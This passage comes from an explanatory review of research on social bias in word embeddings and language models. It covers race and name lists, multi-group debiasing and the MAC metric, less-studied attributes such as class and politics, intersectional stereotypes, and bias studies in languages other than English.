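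Rarity could also distort the scores of the names that remain, as word frequency distorted gender scores in the experiment with shuffled text. If the African American names on a list are rarer than the European American ones, some of the measured difference could come from frequency. The experiment did not cover race, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Names also depend on when and where someone was born. Field and colleagues cite research showing that Black and white children in the United States did not have distinctly different names before the 1970s, so a list of distinctively Black names represents older Black Americans poorly. Names taken from the US census work poorly on Twitter, and names can't be translated the way words for groups can. When Anne Lauscher and Goran Glavaš extended WEAT to other languages in 2019, they left out the race test because naming conventions differ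 too much.

A name can suggest social class as well as race. If the names on one list suggest a lower class than those on the other, the test can't show whether an association with unpleasant words reflects race or class. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a critique of how language researchers use names, adds that some papers make unfounded assumptions, such as that certain names have an unambiguous gender in every language.

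Newer research uses better name data but still has to exclude most people. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) started from voter records in six Southern US states, which link more than 136,000 first names to racial and ethnic groups. The researchers took the 1,000 most frequent names for each of five groups (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Other), but many names appeared in several groups. They therefore used an embedding model to score how distinctive each name was:

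distinctiveness = cosine with the name's own group − highest cosine with any other group

The study used the 20 most distinctive male names and the 20 most distinctive female names for each group, 200 in all, and inserted them into 211 short biographies without changing anything else. This is a good way to isolate the effect of a name. But the selection favours names that an embedding model already associates closely with one group, so the results are less informative about people whose names are common in several groups, whom a system might treat quite differently.

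### Extending debiasing to three groups

Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiasing method needs two groups, because it looks for a line from one to the other. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended it to three or more. They trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences that American users had written on Reddit, a discussion site. Their method has four steps:

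1. Choose sets of seed words with one word for each group, such as "black", "caucasian" and "asian", or "judaism", "christianity" and "islam".
2. Average the vectors in each set, and subtract the average from each vector in it.
3. Apply principal component analysis to all these differences together and keep the first few directions, b₁ to bₖ. These form the bias subspace, which replaces the bias axis.
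4. Neutralise and equalise as in the two-group method, using the whole subspace.

With two groups, the differences from the average point in opposite directions along one line, so a single axis is enough. With three groups they lie in a plane, so it can take two directions to capture them. Neutralising a word w subtracts its component along every direction that was kept:

component = (w · b₁) b₁ + ... + (w · bₖ) bₖ

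new w = (w − component) / |w − component|

In an invented embedding with four numbers per word, "black" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "white" is (0, 1, 0, 0) and "asian" is (0, 0, 1, 0). "Runner" is (0.50, 0.10, 0.30, 0.81), so its cosines with the three groups are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.30. Removing the plane spanned by the differences between the group vectors replaces each of the first three numbers with their average, 0.30. After rescaling, "runner" is (0.31, 0.31, 0.31, 0.84), equally close to all three groups.

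Manzini and colleagues call this full procedure hard debiasing. They also extended the gentler variant of the two-group method, which they call soft debiasing.

A plane lacks one useful feature of the bias axis, whose two ends correspond to male and female. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives the size of a word's bias component but doesn't show the extreme for each group.

To test the method they introduced a measure called mean average cosine similarity (MAC). Despite its name, it averages cosine distances, which are 1 minus the cosine:

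MAC = mean of (1 − cos(t, a))

Here t runs over words for the groups and a runs over stereotype words, and each list of stereotypes has equal weight. A score of 1 means the two kinds of word are unrelated on average, and Manzini and colleagues count a move toward 1 as a reduction in bias.

| Type of bias | MAC before | After hard debiasing | After soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
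| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All six changes were statistically significant, though the change from hard debiasing for race was only modestly so (p = 0.03). The vectors also remained useful, as scores on three standard language tasks, such as labelling words as nouns or verbs, changed by less than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

But much of the bias was still recoverable. Manzini and colleagues repeated one of Gonen and Goldberg's tests on job titles, correlating each title's original lean toward a religion with the number of its neighbours that lean the same way. For "muslim", the correlation fell from 0.858 to 0.712 after they removed three directions. For "jew", removing one direction raised it slightly, from 0.767 to 0.795.

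### What does a better MAC score mean?

The "runner" example shows a problem with MAC. Neutralising the word removes the differences between the three groups, but its average distance from them falls from 0.70 to 0.69, which is a slightly worse MAC score.

MAC can also miss large differences between groups. If a word had cosines of 0.30, 0 and −0.30 with the three groups, MAC would be exactly 1, its ideal score. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, point out that MAC uses direct associations, while WEAT and DirectBias use contrasts between groups. They conclude that all three measures are only partially meaningful. MAC's flaw seems the most basic, because stereotyping usually means treating groups differently.

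The difference appears in real vectors. *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness* (Schlender and Spanakis, 2020) tested the multi-group method on words for Christianity, Islam and Judaism in three ready-made embeddings. It compared the method with conceptor debiasing, which dampens the biased directions instead of deleting them. In this table, numbers closer to zero mean less measured bias.

| Embedding and measure | Before | Hard debiasing | Conceptor debiasing |
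|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec, WEAT | 0.395 | 0.001 | 0.171 |
| Word2vec, distance of MAC from 1 | 0.118 | 0.110 | 0.004 |
| GloVe, WEAT | 0.676 | 0.038 | 0.063 |
| GloVe, distance of MAC from 1 | 0.168 | 0.156 | 0.0003 |
| ConceptNet, WEAT | 0.767 | 0.004 | 0.303 |
| ConceptNet, distance of MAC from 1 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Hard debiasing almost eliminates the bias measured by WEAT but barely changes the bias measured by MAC. Before debiasing, ConceptNet is the most biased of the three embeddings on WEAT and the least biased on MAC. Schlender and Spanakis suggest that hard debiasing may introduce new bias that only MAC detects. The simpler explanation is that hard debiasing makes the groups equal without moving them away from the stereotype words, as happened with "runner".

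They also used a third measure, which Chris Sweeney and Maryam Najafian had introduced in 2019 to study bias by nationality and religion. It trains a classifier to tell positive words from negative ones, then uses the classifier to rate words for each group. The score is zero if the classifier rates every group equally negative. This works for any number of groups, so it suits nationality better than a test built for two groups. Hard debiasing did best on this measure too, with scores of 0.0002 or less in all three embeddings.

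*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) raises two further objections to MAC. The original paper had no control words, so nobody could tell whether an average cosine of 0.108 for race was unusual. MAC also does not account for which stereotype is applied to which group. The pair "jew" and "greedy" counts the same as "quran" and "greedy", although only the first is a familiar stereotype.

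The evidence of bias looked weaker when control words were added and the stereotypes were matched to the groups. In the Google News and GloVe vectors, words for a racial group were not systematically closer to that group's stereotypes than to those of other groups. In the Reddit vectors, words for race were closer to stereotype words than to control words, but again there was no clear difference between a group's own stereotypes and those of other groups.

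The reanalysis seriously weakens Manzini and colleagues' evidence, but it doesn't show that the vectors are free of racial stereotypes. The race test has only 15 stereotype words, so a moderate difference could easily go undetected. The words include "slave" and "criminal" for Black people, "engineer" and "laborer" for Asian people, and "manager" and "hillbilly" for white people. The reanalysis also did not repeat Caliskan and colleagues' tests of names and pleasantness, which are separate evidence.

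Debiasing did not clearly help with race. The average gap between a group's own stereotypes and other groups' stereotypes closed, but Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found that this was mainly because "asian" and "asia" had moved much closer to stereotypes of other groups. The pattern for most of the other words stayed roughly the same. Debiasing also affected ordinary words for human qualities. The share of their cosines with the race words that fell within the range the original study treated as unbiased dropped from 67% to 55%.

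The analogy in the paper's title is weak evidence as well. Schlender and Spanakis scored it at 0.073 in the Google News vectors, compared with 0.264 for "programmer" and "homemaker" and 0.383 for "cat is to kitten as dog is to puppy". Manzini and colleagues found their analogies in Reddit text, where the score may well be higher. They also trained five sets of vectors and kept only the analogies that appeared in all five. This was a sensible precaution, because Pia Sommerauer and Antske Fokkens found in 2019 that the words associated with "race" can change between training runs of the same model.

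Papers have continued to use MAC despite these criticisms. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) used it to score debiasing for gender, race and religion together, and *From Prejudice to Parity* (2024) chose it as its main measure. Both treat a higher score as a success. A higher score shows that words for groups have moved away from stereotype words on average, but a paper would also need a measure that compares the groups to claim that the vectors represent them more equally.

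### Which groups appear

Black Americans are the most studied group. In Field and colleagues' table, they appear in at least 24 of the 47 schemes, counting only those that compare Black and white people, with or without Asian and Hispanic people. Asian or Hispanic people appear in at most 25, even if every scheme with four or more groups included one or the other. The table doesn't show whether Asian or Hispanic people are studied more.

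Methods built for several groups are often tested on only a few. Manzini and colleagues included Asian people but not Hispanic people. *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings* (Popović, Lemmerich and Strohmaier, 2020) debiased vectors for gender, race and religion at the same time, but represented race only with Black and white names. One of its methods reduced the measured racial bias to zero in all three embeddings tested by spacing the group words evenly in a circle, so readers can infer little from the score about groups that were left out of the circle.

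Field and colleagues found very few papers that covered Native Americans or Pacific Islanders, even though many papers used US census categories, which include both. Their table has no separate category for Middle Eastern or Roma people, so it doesn't show how many papers studied them.

Some recent tests of language models cover more groups. *With a Grain of SALT* (2024) compares six, including American Indians and Native Hawaiians. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) includes American Indians and Alaska Natives among its simulated library users. It trained classifiers to predict a user's race or ethnicity from a model's reply. Of 18 combinations of model and classifier, only one did significantly better than chance, by 1.93 percentage points. That is reassuring for library questions, but the same models might treat these groups differently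 in other tasks. Neither study has a category for Middle Eastern or Roma people.

Some groups are missing from studies because researchers lack enough data on them. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), which looks for signals of race inside language models, limited its analysis of medical text to white, Asian and Black patients. The only suitable dataset the researchers found had too few patients from other groups to train on.

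### Where race ends and nationality begins

Papers often use "race", "ethnicity" and "nationality" without saying how they differ. The seed words in Manzini and colleagues' race test include "black", "african" and "africa". The first names a racial group, the second could refer to ancestry or origin, and the third names a continent. News about a war or an election in Africa could move the vector for "africa", which would show up in the test as a change in racial bias even though the news had nothing to do with Black Americans.

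Official categories don't always match how people and researchers understand race. The US census treats Hispanic as an ethnicity, but Field and colleagues cite surveys in which two-thirds of Hispanic people consider it part of their racial background. The census doesn't treat Jewish as a race either, although some researchers count antisemitism as racism. Categories also vary by country. The American ones don't include caste, but *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates training text in Indian languages, has separate Hindi word lists for caste, race, religion, and region or language.

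In research on languages other than English, Puttick and colleagues found papers that used the terms "population", "migration" or "cultural differences". They couldn't always tell whether the researchers meant something specific or were avoiding the words "race" and "ethnicity". Some researchers may worry that using those words will reinforce racist beliefs or damage their careers, and "race" is less acceptable in some languages than in others. But the substitutes can change what a study measures. Hostility toward migrants might reflect their skin colour, nationality, religion or legal status, and a test that uses only the word "migrant" can't separate these causes.

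Other researchers study skin colour directly. Two of the papers that Puttick and colleagues reviewed use the category "color/ethnicity". In *Digital Skin, Digital Bias*, Li, Aljedaani and colleagues (2026) look for bias between emoji of different skin tones. Skin tone is easier to define than race, but skin tones vary within a race and overlap between races.

Word choice also affects how many papers a review finds. Field and colleagues searched only for "race", "racial" and "racism", and deliberately treated papers that use euphemisms as not engaging substantially with race. This rule is defensible for judging how openly a field discusses racism, but it undercounts research on the groups concerned, probably more so for Europe than for the United States.

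## Which groups have received little study, and what is known about them?

Religion, age, class, disability, sexual orientation and politics appear in far fewer papers than gender does. The broadest evidence on them comes from one experiment, which Rozado ran because the papers he had counted barely mentioned these subjects. It covers all of these except disability, and also covers physical appearance.

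### Eight attributes in one experiment

Rozado used seven ready-made sets of English vectors: word2vec trained on Google News, two sets from fastText, and four from GloVe, one of them trained on Twitter. He built axes for eight kinds of attribute (the six less-studied ones plus gender and ethnicity) and followed the same steps for each:

1. Choose words for two contrasting groups, such as old and young people. These are the two poles.
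2. Add up the vectors in each pole and scale both sums to length one.
3. Subtract one pole from the other to get an axis.
4. Project 3,623 words onto the axis. The words come from the Harvard General Inquirer, a dictionary in which people have labelled words as positive or negative.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the labels and the positions on the axis.

Rank correlation uses only the order of the words. Suppose six words fall along an axis from old to young in the order "sick", "bitter", "kind", "reckless", "cheerful", "lively". The three positive words, "kind", "cheerful" and "lively", are mostly toward the young end, and the correlation between position and positivity is 0.68. Swapping "kind" and "reckless" would put all three positive words at the young end and raise the correlation to 0.88, the highest value possible with three positive and three negative words.

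Rozado first tried the method on axes where the answer was obvious, such as disease to health and dictatorship to democracy. The positive words fell toward health and democracy, as they should. These were the results for people:

| Axis | Where the positive words fell | How consistent the result was |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, general words | Toward women and girls | All embeddings except the Twitter one |
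| Gender, first names | Close to neutral | Five of seven embeddings |
| Ethnicity, words for groups | Mixed | Directions differed |
| Ethnicity, first names | Away from names popular among African Americans | Most embeddings |
| Age | Toward the young | Consistent |
| Looks | Toward the good-looking | Consistent |
| Class | Toward the wealthy, away from the middle and working classes | Consistent |
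| Sexual orientation | No clear direction | Embeddings disagreed |
| Religious belief | Toward believers | Several embeddings |
| Christians and Muslims | Toward Christians | Consistent, mild to moderate |
| Politics | Toward liberals, away from conservatives | All seven embeddings |

He then repeated the experiment with 16 more lists of positive and negative words. Results from different lists had an average correlation of 0.84, so they don't depend on one dictionary's labels. He also removed a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the words in each pole, 500 times. Removing 25% made almost no difference, and even the larger cuts rarely reversed a result.

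One of the 16 lists was the WEAT's set of 50 pleasant and unpleasant words, and its results sometimes differed from those of the other lists. It showed no link between gender and pleasantness, and its negative words were nearer to religious belief than to unbelief. Rozado concludes that 50 words are too few to show how a set of vectors portrays a group overall. That seems right, and it applies to many of the papers that have reused the list. But his main dictionary, which has 3,623 words, also failed to show a very slight negative association that most of the other lists showed for common nouns referring to African Americans.

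The results from the seven embeddings had an average correlation of 0.77, but the embeddings are not independent sources of evidence, because three learned from crawls of the web and two learned partly from Wikipedia. Statistical significance adds little support, since with 3,623 words even a correlation of 0.08 would be nearly five standard errors from zero.

### Positive words can carry a stereotype

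Rozado argues that worries about bias against women in word vectors are "perhaps overstated", because positive words lie nearer to words for women than to words for men overall. He points out that researchers who cite "programmer" and "engineer" as male words seldom mention that "janitor", "plumber", "beggar" and "murderer" are also nearer to words for men. This is a fair complaint about selective examples, but neither point shows that the vectors are free of harmful bias against women.

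In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) ran several association tests on men's and women's names in the same GloVe vectors. A positive effect size means that men's names are relatively closer to the first kind of word in a test.

| Words compared | Effect size for men's names |
|---|---|
| Pleasant and unpleasant | −1.31 |
| Likeable and unlikeable | +1.29 |
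| Competent and incompetent | +1.62 |
| Stereotypically male and female jobs | +1.59 |
| Career and family | +1.81 |

Women's names are closer to pleasant words, while men's names are closer to words for competence and careers. (The test checks for significance in one direction only, so it can't show whether the −1.31 is significant.) A program that used these vectors to rank job applicants could easily favour men. The direction of the association differs even between "pleasant" and "likeable". An average over thousands of positive words describes the general tone in which people write about a group, and a group can score well on that average but badly on the qualities employers care about.

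The choice of pole words is a deeper problem. Removing some of them at random shows that Rozado's lists are internally consistent, but not that another researcher would have picked similar ones. Some axes also come close to assuming their own result. An axis for looks needs words such as "beautiful" at one end, and those words are already positive. The correlation is then mainly evidence that being beautiful is considered good, which was already clear, and much weaker evidence of how people treat those who are plain.

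Rozado doubts that all of these associations should be called "bias", since people fear death, which is closely linked to old age, and most would rather be rich than poor. He would call such preferences bias in the ordinary sense only when they turn into stereotypes that marginalise people, and he admits that it is hard to say when this happens. He still reports all his results as bias because earlier researchers had used the word that way for gender and race. He would prefer separate terms for a model that reproduces accurate but unequal statistics and for one that misrepresents a group.

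Negative words also differ in what they convey. A dictionary may label both "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" as negative, although the first invites sympathy and the second expresses blame. If the words near a group's name are mostly about suffering, the text may be describing injustice.

### Religion

This ambiguity matters most for the result on Muslims. Negative words were nearer to words for Muslims than to words for Christians in Rozado's main test and with every additional word list, so this is one of his firmer findings. But news about wars in Muslim countries would produce the same pattern whether it described the victims or the fighters. The result is also relative, so it could appear even if words for both religions were closer to positive words than to negative ones.

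The finding about the non-religious is weaker. It appeared in only some of the seven embeddings, was very mild with the additional lists, and reversed with the WEAT words.

Studies of specific religious stereotypes would complement these tests of general tone. Manzini and colleagues made an early attempt with word lists for Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but as with race, their measure couldn't distinguish a group's own stereotypes from those of other groups.

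### Age and disability

Most of the evidence on age and disability comes from two of the original WEAT tests. Researchers rerun them with the rest of the set, usually without much comment. Of the 92 association tests that Tan and Celis applied to language models, only six concerned age or disability, compared with 34 for gender and 31 for race.

The age test uses first names common among younger and older people. In GloVe, both sets of names were closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, but the difference was larger for young people's names. Rozado used words for age groups instead of names, and found that negative words fell nearer the old end of his axis. The two methods measure different associations, because a name suggests when someone was born, while a phrase such as "senior citizen" often appears in text about illness, care and pensions. Rozado also found negative words nearer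 to words for boys than to words for girls, a comparison that isn't possible with the name test.

The other test measures whether words for mental illness are relatively closer to "temporary" and words for physical illness to "permanent". It is often treated as a test of disability, but it doesn't compare disabled people with anyone else, and it leaves out blindness, deafness and most other disabilities.

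Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, repeated both tests on contextual embeddings. Because a word's vector in these models depends on the sentence it appears in, they collected sentences containing the test words from 500 million Reddit comments. They drew one vector at random for each word, calculated the WEAT effect size and repeated this 10,000 times. The final score is an average of these effect sizes that gives less weight to more variable samples. They ran the procedure once with sentences drawn separately for each model and once with the same sentences for all four models.

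| Model | Illness, random sentences | Illness, shared sentences | Age, random sentences | Age, shared sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| BERT | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| GPT | 0.08 | −0.23 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.10 | −0.21 | −0.16 | −0.14 |

The link between mental illness and words like "temporary" is clear in ELMo and BERT, the two models in the table that use the words on both sides of a given word. In GPT and GPT-2, the direction of the link depends on which sentences the researchers used. The age effect nearly disappears, which could mean that these models carry less bias against old people, or just that a name in a Reddit comment is weak evidence of the person's age.

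Most of the 16 scores in the table have p-values below 10⁻²⁷, including some scores close to zero and both of GPT's contradictory scores for illness. With 10,000 samples, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the size and stability of a score are more informative than its p-value.

Some of the clearest evidence on disability comes from programs that detect toxic language or judge whether a text is positive. Guo and Caliskan cite a 2020 paper by Hutchinson and colleagues that found undesirable biases toward mentions of disability in these programs. A comment could therefore be rated worse because its author mentions being disabled, which is closer to an actual harm than any association between illness and permanence.

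In a 2022 paper quoted by Ghosh and Wilson, Venkit and colleagues complain that little earlier work had dealt with bias about disability. The less common subjects in Ghosh and Wilson's corpus include teenagers, people who stutter and speakers of lesser-known dialects of Arabic and German. The paper on stuttering concerns speech recognition, where the difficulty comes from how people talk, so a study of written words would miss it.

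### Class

For class there is more to go on. Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, examined how English vectors relate personality traits to rich and poor people, as well as to men and women and to Black and white people. They took 100 trait words, the 50 most positive and 50 most negative from a longer list. Each trait gets a score:

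class score = mean cosine with 12 words for rich − mean cosine with 12 words for poor

A trait with a positive score counts as "rich". The traits were split fairly evenly between the two sides, with 62% counted as rich in GloVe vectors trained on web pages, 49% in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, and 43% in fastText.

Charlesworth and colleagues rescaled the scores to make the groups more equal in size, then divided the traits into four groups by class and race, and again by class and gender. In every group that included "rich", 69% to 78% of the traits were positive, compared with 18% to 28% in every group that included "poor". When they divided the traits by race and gender without class, 43% to 56% were positive in each group. In these vectors, class is much more closely related than race or gender to whether a trait is positive. This agrees with Rozado's result and suggests that researchers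 have studied class too little.

The word "poor" also means "bad", as in "poor quality", and its static vector mixes the two meanings. Charlesworth and colleagues answer that their lists also include less ambiguous words, such as "wealthy" and "affluent", and that shorter lists of four words gave similar results. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because all the lists use the words that people most readily associate with wealth and poverty, and few of those are neutral.

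They also report that the rich come out as warm, competent and dominant, which they call a halo effect. This is surprising because people in surveys often describe the rich as competent but cold. The trait list may explain the difference. Of the traits linked to rich men, 70% were positive, 70% warm, 70% competent and 70% dominant, and the four figures are just as close for several other groups. If a list contains only very good and very bad traits, the positive traits are mostly also the warm and competent ones, so a mixed stereotype has little chance to appear. A list with more traits like "shrewd" or "easygoing" would be a better test.

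### Sexual orientation and politics

Researchers can use first names to study race and gender because names often reveal both. As Charlesworth and colleagues note, names don't reveal sexual orientation, religion, disability or body weight, so researchers have to use explicit words for those groups. This is difficult for sexual orientation, at least, because "straight" has many meanings and people use "gay" and "queer" as descriptions, as insults and with pride. Rozado's embeddings gave neutral or conflicting results for sexual orientation, which could easily come from this mixed usage. Hostile and friendly text would then cancel out in the average, so his result is poor evidence that the vectors represent gay and straight people alike.

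His result on politics was much more consistent. He examined it further with 3,872 pairs of opposites from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. He drew an axis through each pair, such as "unintelligent" and "intelligent", and measured how closely it aligned with the axis from conservatives to liberals. The conservative end matched words such as "narrowminded", "intolerant", "stingy" and "uneducated", and the liberal end matched "broad-minded", "generous" and "tolerant". Sympathy for victims can't explain these negative words, because they are judgments of character.

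Older meanings of the words might explain some of it. "Liberal" can also mean "generous", as in a liberal helping, and "broad-minded" is a standard dictionary definition. If the poles contain the word "liberal", these uses would pull the liberal end toward "generous" in English text of any political leaning.

The vectors also can't show who holds the opinion. An article in which a liberal calls conservatives intolerant and one in which a conservative complains about being called intolerant would both move "conservative" toward "intolerant". Rozado's finding shows that the two words share contexts across news, Wikipedia and social media, but not that the writers of those texts disliked conservatives. The association would still be a risk for a program that profiles people from their posts.

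One way to find out would be to train separate vectors on text whose politics are known. Rozado cites a 2019 paper by Knoche and colleagues, who looked for biases in politically slanted wikis. *Diachronic Analysis of German Parliamentary Proceedings* (2021) applied bias tests to records of German parliamentary debates to trace shifts in ideology. Both papers use vectors mainly to study political text, so a review that counts only faults in technology is unlikely to include them.

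### Black women and the test of pleasantness

All of the studies so far treat, or could treat, people as members of one group at a time. Intersectional bias is bias against people who belong to several groups at once, such as Black women, that does not show up when each group is studied separately. The idea comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, and such bias is harder to measure than it may seem.

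Tan and Celis measured how strongly the names of four groups were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. They compared white men with groups that differ from them in race, gender, or both. If the disadvantages add up or multiply, the gap between white men and Black women should be the largest. These are the effect sizes for GloVe and for the smaller of two versions of BERT. A positive number means the first group is relatively closer to pleasant words.

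| Comparison | GloVe, single words | BERT, whole sentence | BERT, name within the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men, Black men | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| White men, white women | −0.22 | 0.14 | −0.59 |
| White men, Black women | 0.48 | 1.48 | 0.42 |
| White women, Black women | 1.19 | 1.35 | 0.98 |
| Black men, Black women | −0.63 | 0.89 | −0.43 |

Only the middle column shows the expected pattern. In GloVe, Black women's names are closer to pleasant words than Black men's names are, so the gap between white men and Black women is less than half the gap between white and Black men. The same happens in BERT when the researchers use the vector for the name instead of the vector for the whole sentence.

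Tan and Celis nevertheless conclude that bias is worse for Black women than for people who differ from white men only in race or only in gender. They base this on the cases in which the gap between white men and Black women was statistically significant, and in all but one of these it was the largest of the three gaps. But a gap has to be large to be significant, so choosing cases this way favours their conclusion. Across all 20 combinations of model and vector type in their table, the gap for Black women is the largest in 10. If the three gaps were interchangeable, it would be the largest in about seven, so this is weak support at best.

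The result also fits the earlier point about pleasantness. If stereotypes of women are often flattering, Black women will gain from their gender on a test of pleasant words, whatever else people believe about them. Tan and Celis also ran May and colleagues' test for the stereotype of the angry Black woman. It gave an effect size of 1.10 in GloVe, where the general test had shown only a modest gap.

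Lepori (2020), in *Unequal Representations*, compared whole patterns of similarity between words and found that both GloVe and BERT represent women as implicitly white and Black people as implicitly male. Neither representation fits Black women well. He points out that an embedding could represent Black women differently in this way without containing any particular stereotype, so tests that start from stereotypes could miss the difference.

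### Finding stereotypes that belong only to the combination

The WEAT requires researchers to know the stereotype in advance. Guo and Caliskan tried to find the words associated with each group automatically in GloVe. They represented six groups (African American, European American and Mexican American women and men) by first names. To compare a word's closeness to two groups, they used the score that Caliskan and colleagues later applied to gender across the whole vocabulary.

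To find stereotypes of Mexican American women, for example, the method works like this:

1. Score each candidate word for Mexican American women against each of the other five groups.
2. Keep the word if any of the scores is above a threshold. The words kept are the intersectional ones.
3. Score those words again for women against men, and for Mexican Americans against the other racial groups.
4. Remove every word that is above the threshold for gender alone or for race alone. The words left are "emergent", meaning that they belong only to the combination.

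Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and "feisty" scores 0.9 for Mexican American women against white men, 0.3 for women against men and 0.2 for Mexican Americans against white Americans (all invented numbers). The word passes the second step and is kept at the fourth, so it counts as emergent. The formula in the paper's appendix would remove no words at the fourth step, because it keeps any word that passes a single comparison and includes a comparison of each group with itself. The researchers evidently meant the procedure described in the main text.

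Guo and Caliskan used 98 words to check the results. Most came from a 2013 study by Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau, who had asked people to list stereotypes of each group, and the rest were unrelated words. Guo and Caliskan report accuracies between 65% and 85% and compare them with "random" rates of 6% to 14%. Those rates are the proportion of the 98 words that belong on each list, which is the wrong comparison for accuracy because a program that answered "no" to every word would be right most of the time.

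| What the method looked for | Correct words among the 98 | Accuracy of the method | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes of African American women | 14 | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| Stereotypes of Mexican American women | 13 | 82.7% | 86.7% |
| Emergent ones, African American women | 9 | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Emergent ones, Mexican American women | 6 | 65.3% | 93.9% |

The method is less accurate than this trivial rule in every row. It may still be useful, since a program that always answers "no" never finds a stereotype. But accuracy can't show that the method works, and the researchers set the thresholds on the same 98 words they tested it on, which inflates the results. A fair test would use words that weren't used to set the threshold and report how many of the words the method picked were right.

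Guo and Caliskan then used the human lists to test contextual embeddings, with the same procedure as for age and illness. They conclude that intersectional biases are the strongest, but their table only partly supports this. With random sentences, the four intersectional scores in BERT range from 0.67 to 0.86, below the 0.92 for men's names and careers. In GPT, the largest intersectional score is 0.16, below the 0.26 for men and science. The comparison also favours the intersectional tests, because they use words that people had listed as stereotypes of those exact groups, while the race tests use general pleasant and unpleasant words.

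The human lists cover only a few combinations of race and gender, which limits the groups researchers can study. In *Intersectional Stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Ma, Chiang and colleagues (2023) built a larger set of stereotypes with ChatGPT's help and checked it by hand before using it to test three language models. This method makes it much easier to cover new groups, but it may miss stereotypes that language models seldom produce.

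### Crossing two axes

Charlesworth and colleagues used a simpler method that works for any group one can describe in words. They scored each trait on race and on gender, just as for class, and used the two scores as coordinates. A trait nearer to "Black" than to "white" and nearer to "women" than to "men" falls in the quadrant for Black women.

The researchers first tried this method on 143 occupations and compared the result with US labour statistics. The vectors put 59% of occupations in the quarter for white men and 9% in the one for Black women, compared with 48% and 5% in the statistics. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the vectors and the statistics, and they take this as a sign that the method is accurate. The largest discrepancy is for white women, who have 37% of occupations in the statistics and 20% in the vectors.

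Individual occupations were a stricter test. The vectors and the statistics placed 57% of occupations in the same quarter by gender and race, 47% by gender and class, and 51% by race and class. None of these rates was significantly better than chance. When the researchers kept only occupations with a clear majority, such as those with under 30% or over 70% women, agreement rose to about 70%. The method can therefore place clear cases fairly well, but it is unreliable for any single borderline occupation.

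For traits, the paper's best-known figures are 59% for white men and 5% for Black women. They come from one of three static embeddings:

| Share of the 100 traits | GloVe, web pages | GloVe, Wikipedia | fastText, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59% | 46% | 40% |
| White women | 30% | 21% | 24% |
| Black men | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| Black women | 5% | 23% | 21% |

White men have the most traits in all three sets of vectors. Black women have the fewest only in the first set, and in the Wikipedia vectors from GloVe they have slightly more than white women and more than twice as many as Black men. The finding that language makes Black women nearly invisible therefore depends heavily on the choice of vectors.

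Word frequency may also contribute to the lead of white men. Trait words on their side of the map typically occur about 14,000 times per billion words, compared with about 2,600 times for those for Black women. Charlesworth and colleagues interpret this as a sign that powerful groups are associated with everyday words. But vectors for common words tend to resemble one another whatever the words mean, as the experiment with shuffled text showed for "he" and "she". If the words for white people and men are more common than those for Black people and women, some of the same pattern would appear even in text without stereotypes.

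The map has a more basic limit, which its authors acknowledge. It can place a trait with Black women only if the trait is associated with Black people and with women separately. "Hair weaves", Guo and Caliskan's example of an emergent stereotype, is associated with Black women but not with Black people or women in general, so the map could place it anywhere. WordBias, an interactive tool presented in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), has the same limit. It links a word to "Christian males" only if the word is strongly associated with both Christians and males.

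Names avoid this problem because one name can stand for a Black woman, but they work for few attributes beyond race and gender. Contextual embeddings could in principle avoid both problems, since a phrase such as "a rich Black woman" names the whole combination. When Charlesworth and colleagues gave BERT such phrases, the group with the largest share of traits changed from white men to white women, who had 45% to 61% depending on how the vectors were extracted. But they got a single score for each of gender, race and class by averaging over the other two, which removes most of what is specific to a combination before the traits are mapped.

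## What has been studied in languages other than English?

Most of the results so far come from English text. Researchers have tested dozens of other languages, but have concentrated on a few with plenty of text and software, and have again mostly studied gender. They can't simply translate the English tests, because languages differ in grammar and societies differ in which groups face prejudice.

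### Which languages

German is the most common language in the 32 papers that Puttick and colleagues reviewed. They searched only for European languages, so they usually included papers on Chinese or Arabic only if those papers also covered a European language, and they were very unlikely to include a paper on Hindi alone.

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, searched for any language in an international standard list and kept 106 papers published by the end of 2024. They counted tests instead of papers and split each multilingual test into one per language, which gave 376 tests in 67 languages. The two reviews have the same top five:

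| Language | Papers in the European review (of 32) | Tests in the worldwide review (of 376) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 16 | 24 |
| Spanish | 15 | 28 |
| French | 10 | 24 |
| Chinese | 8 | 30 |
| Arabic | 7 | 20 |

Chinese moves from fourth place to first when the search extends beyond Europe. Shares of papers can't be compared with shares of tests, because a paper can count toward several languages but a test counts toward only one.

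The European review lists 16 more languages once each, but these counts are unreliable. It counts Polish and Dutch once each, although at least two of the 32 papers tested each language. It also lists Farsi and Persian separately, though they are two names for the same language. One of the papers, by Lewis and Lupyan, covers 25 languages, so a single appearance doesn't mean that anyone studied that language in depth.

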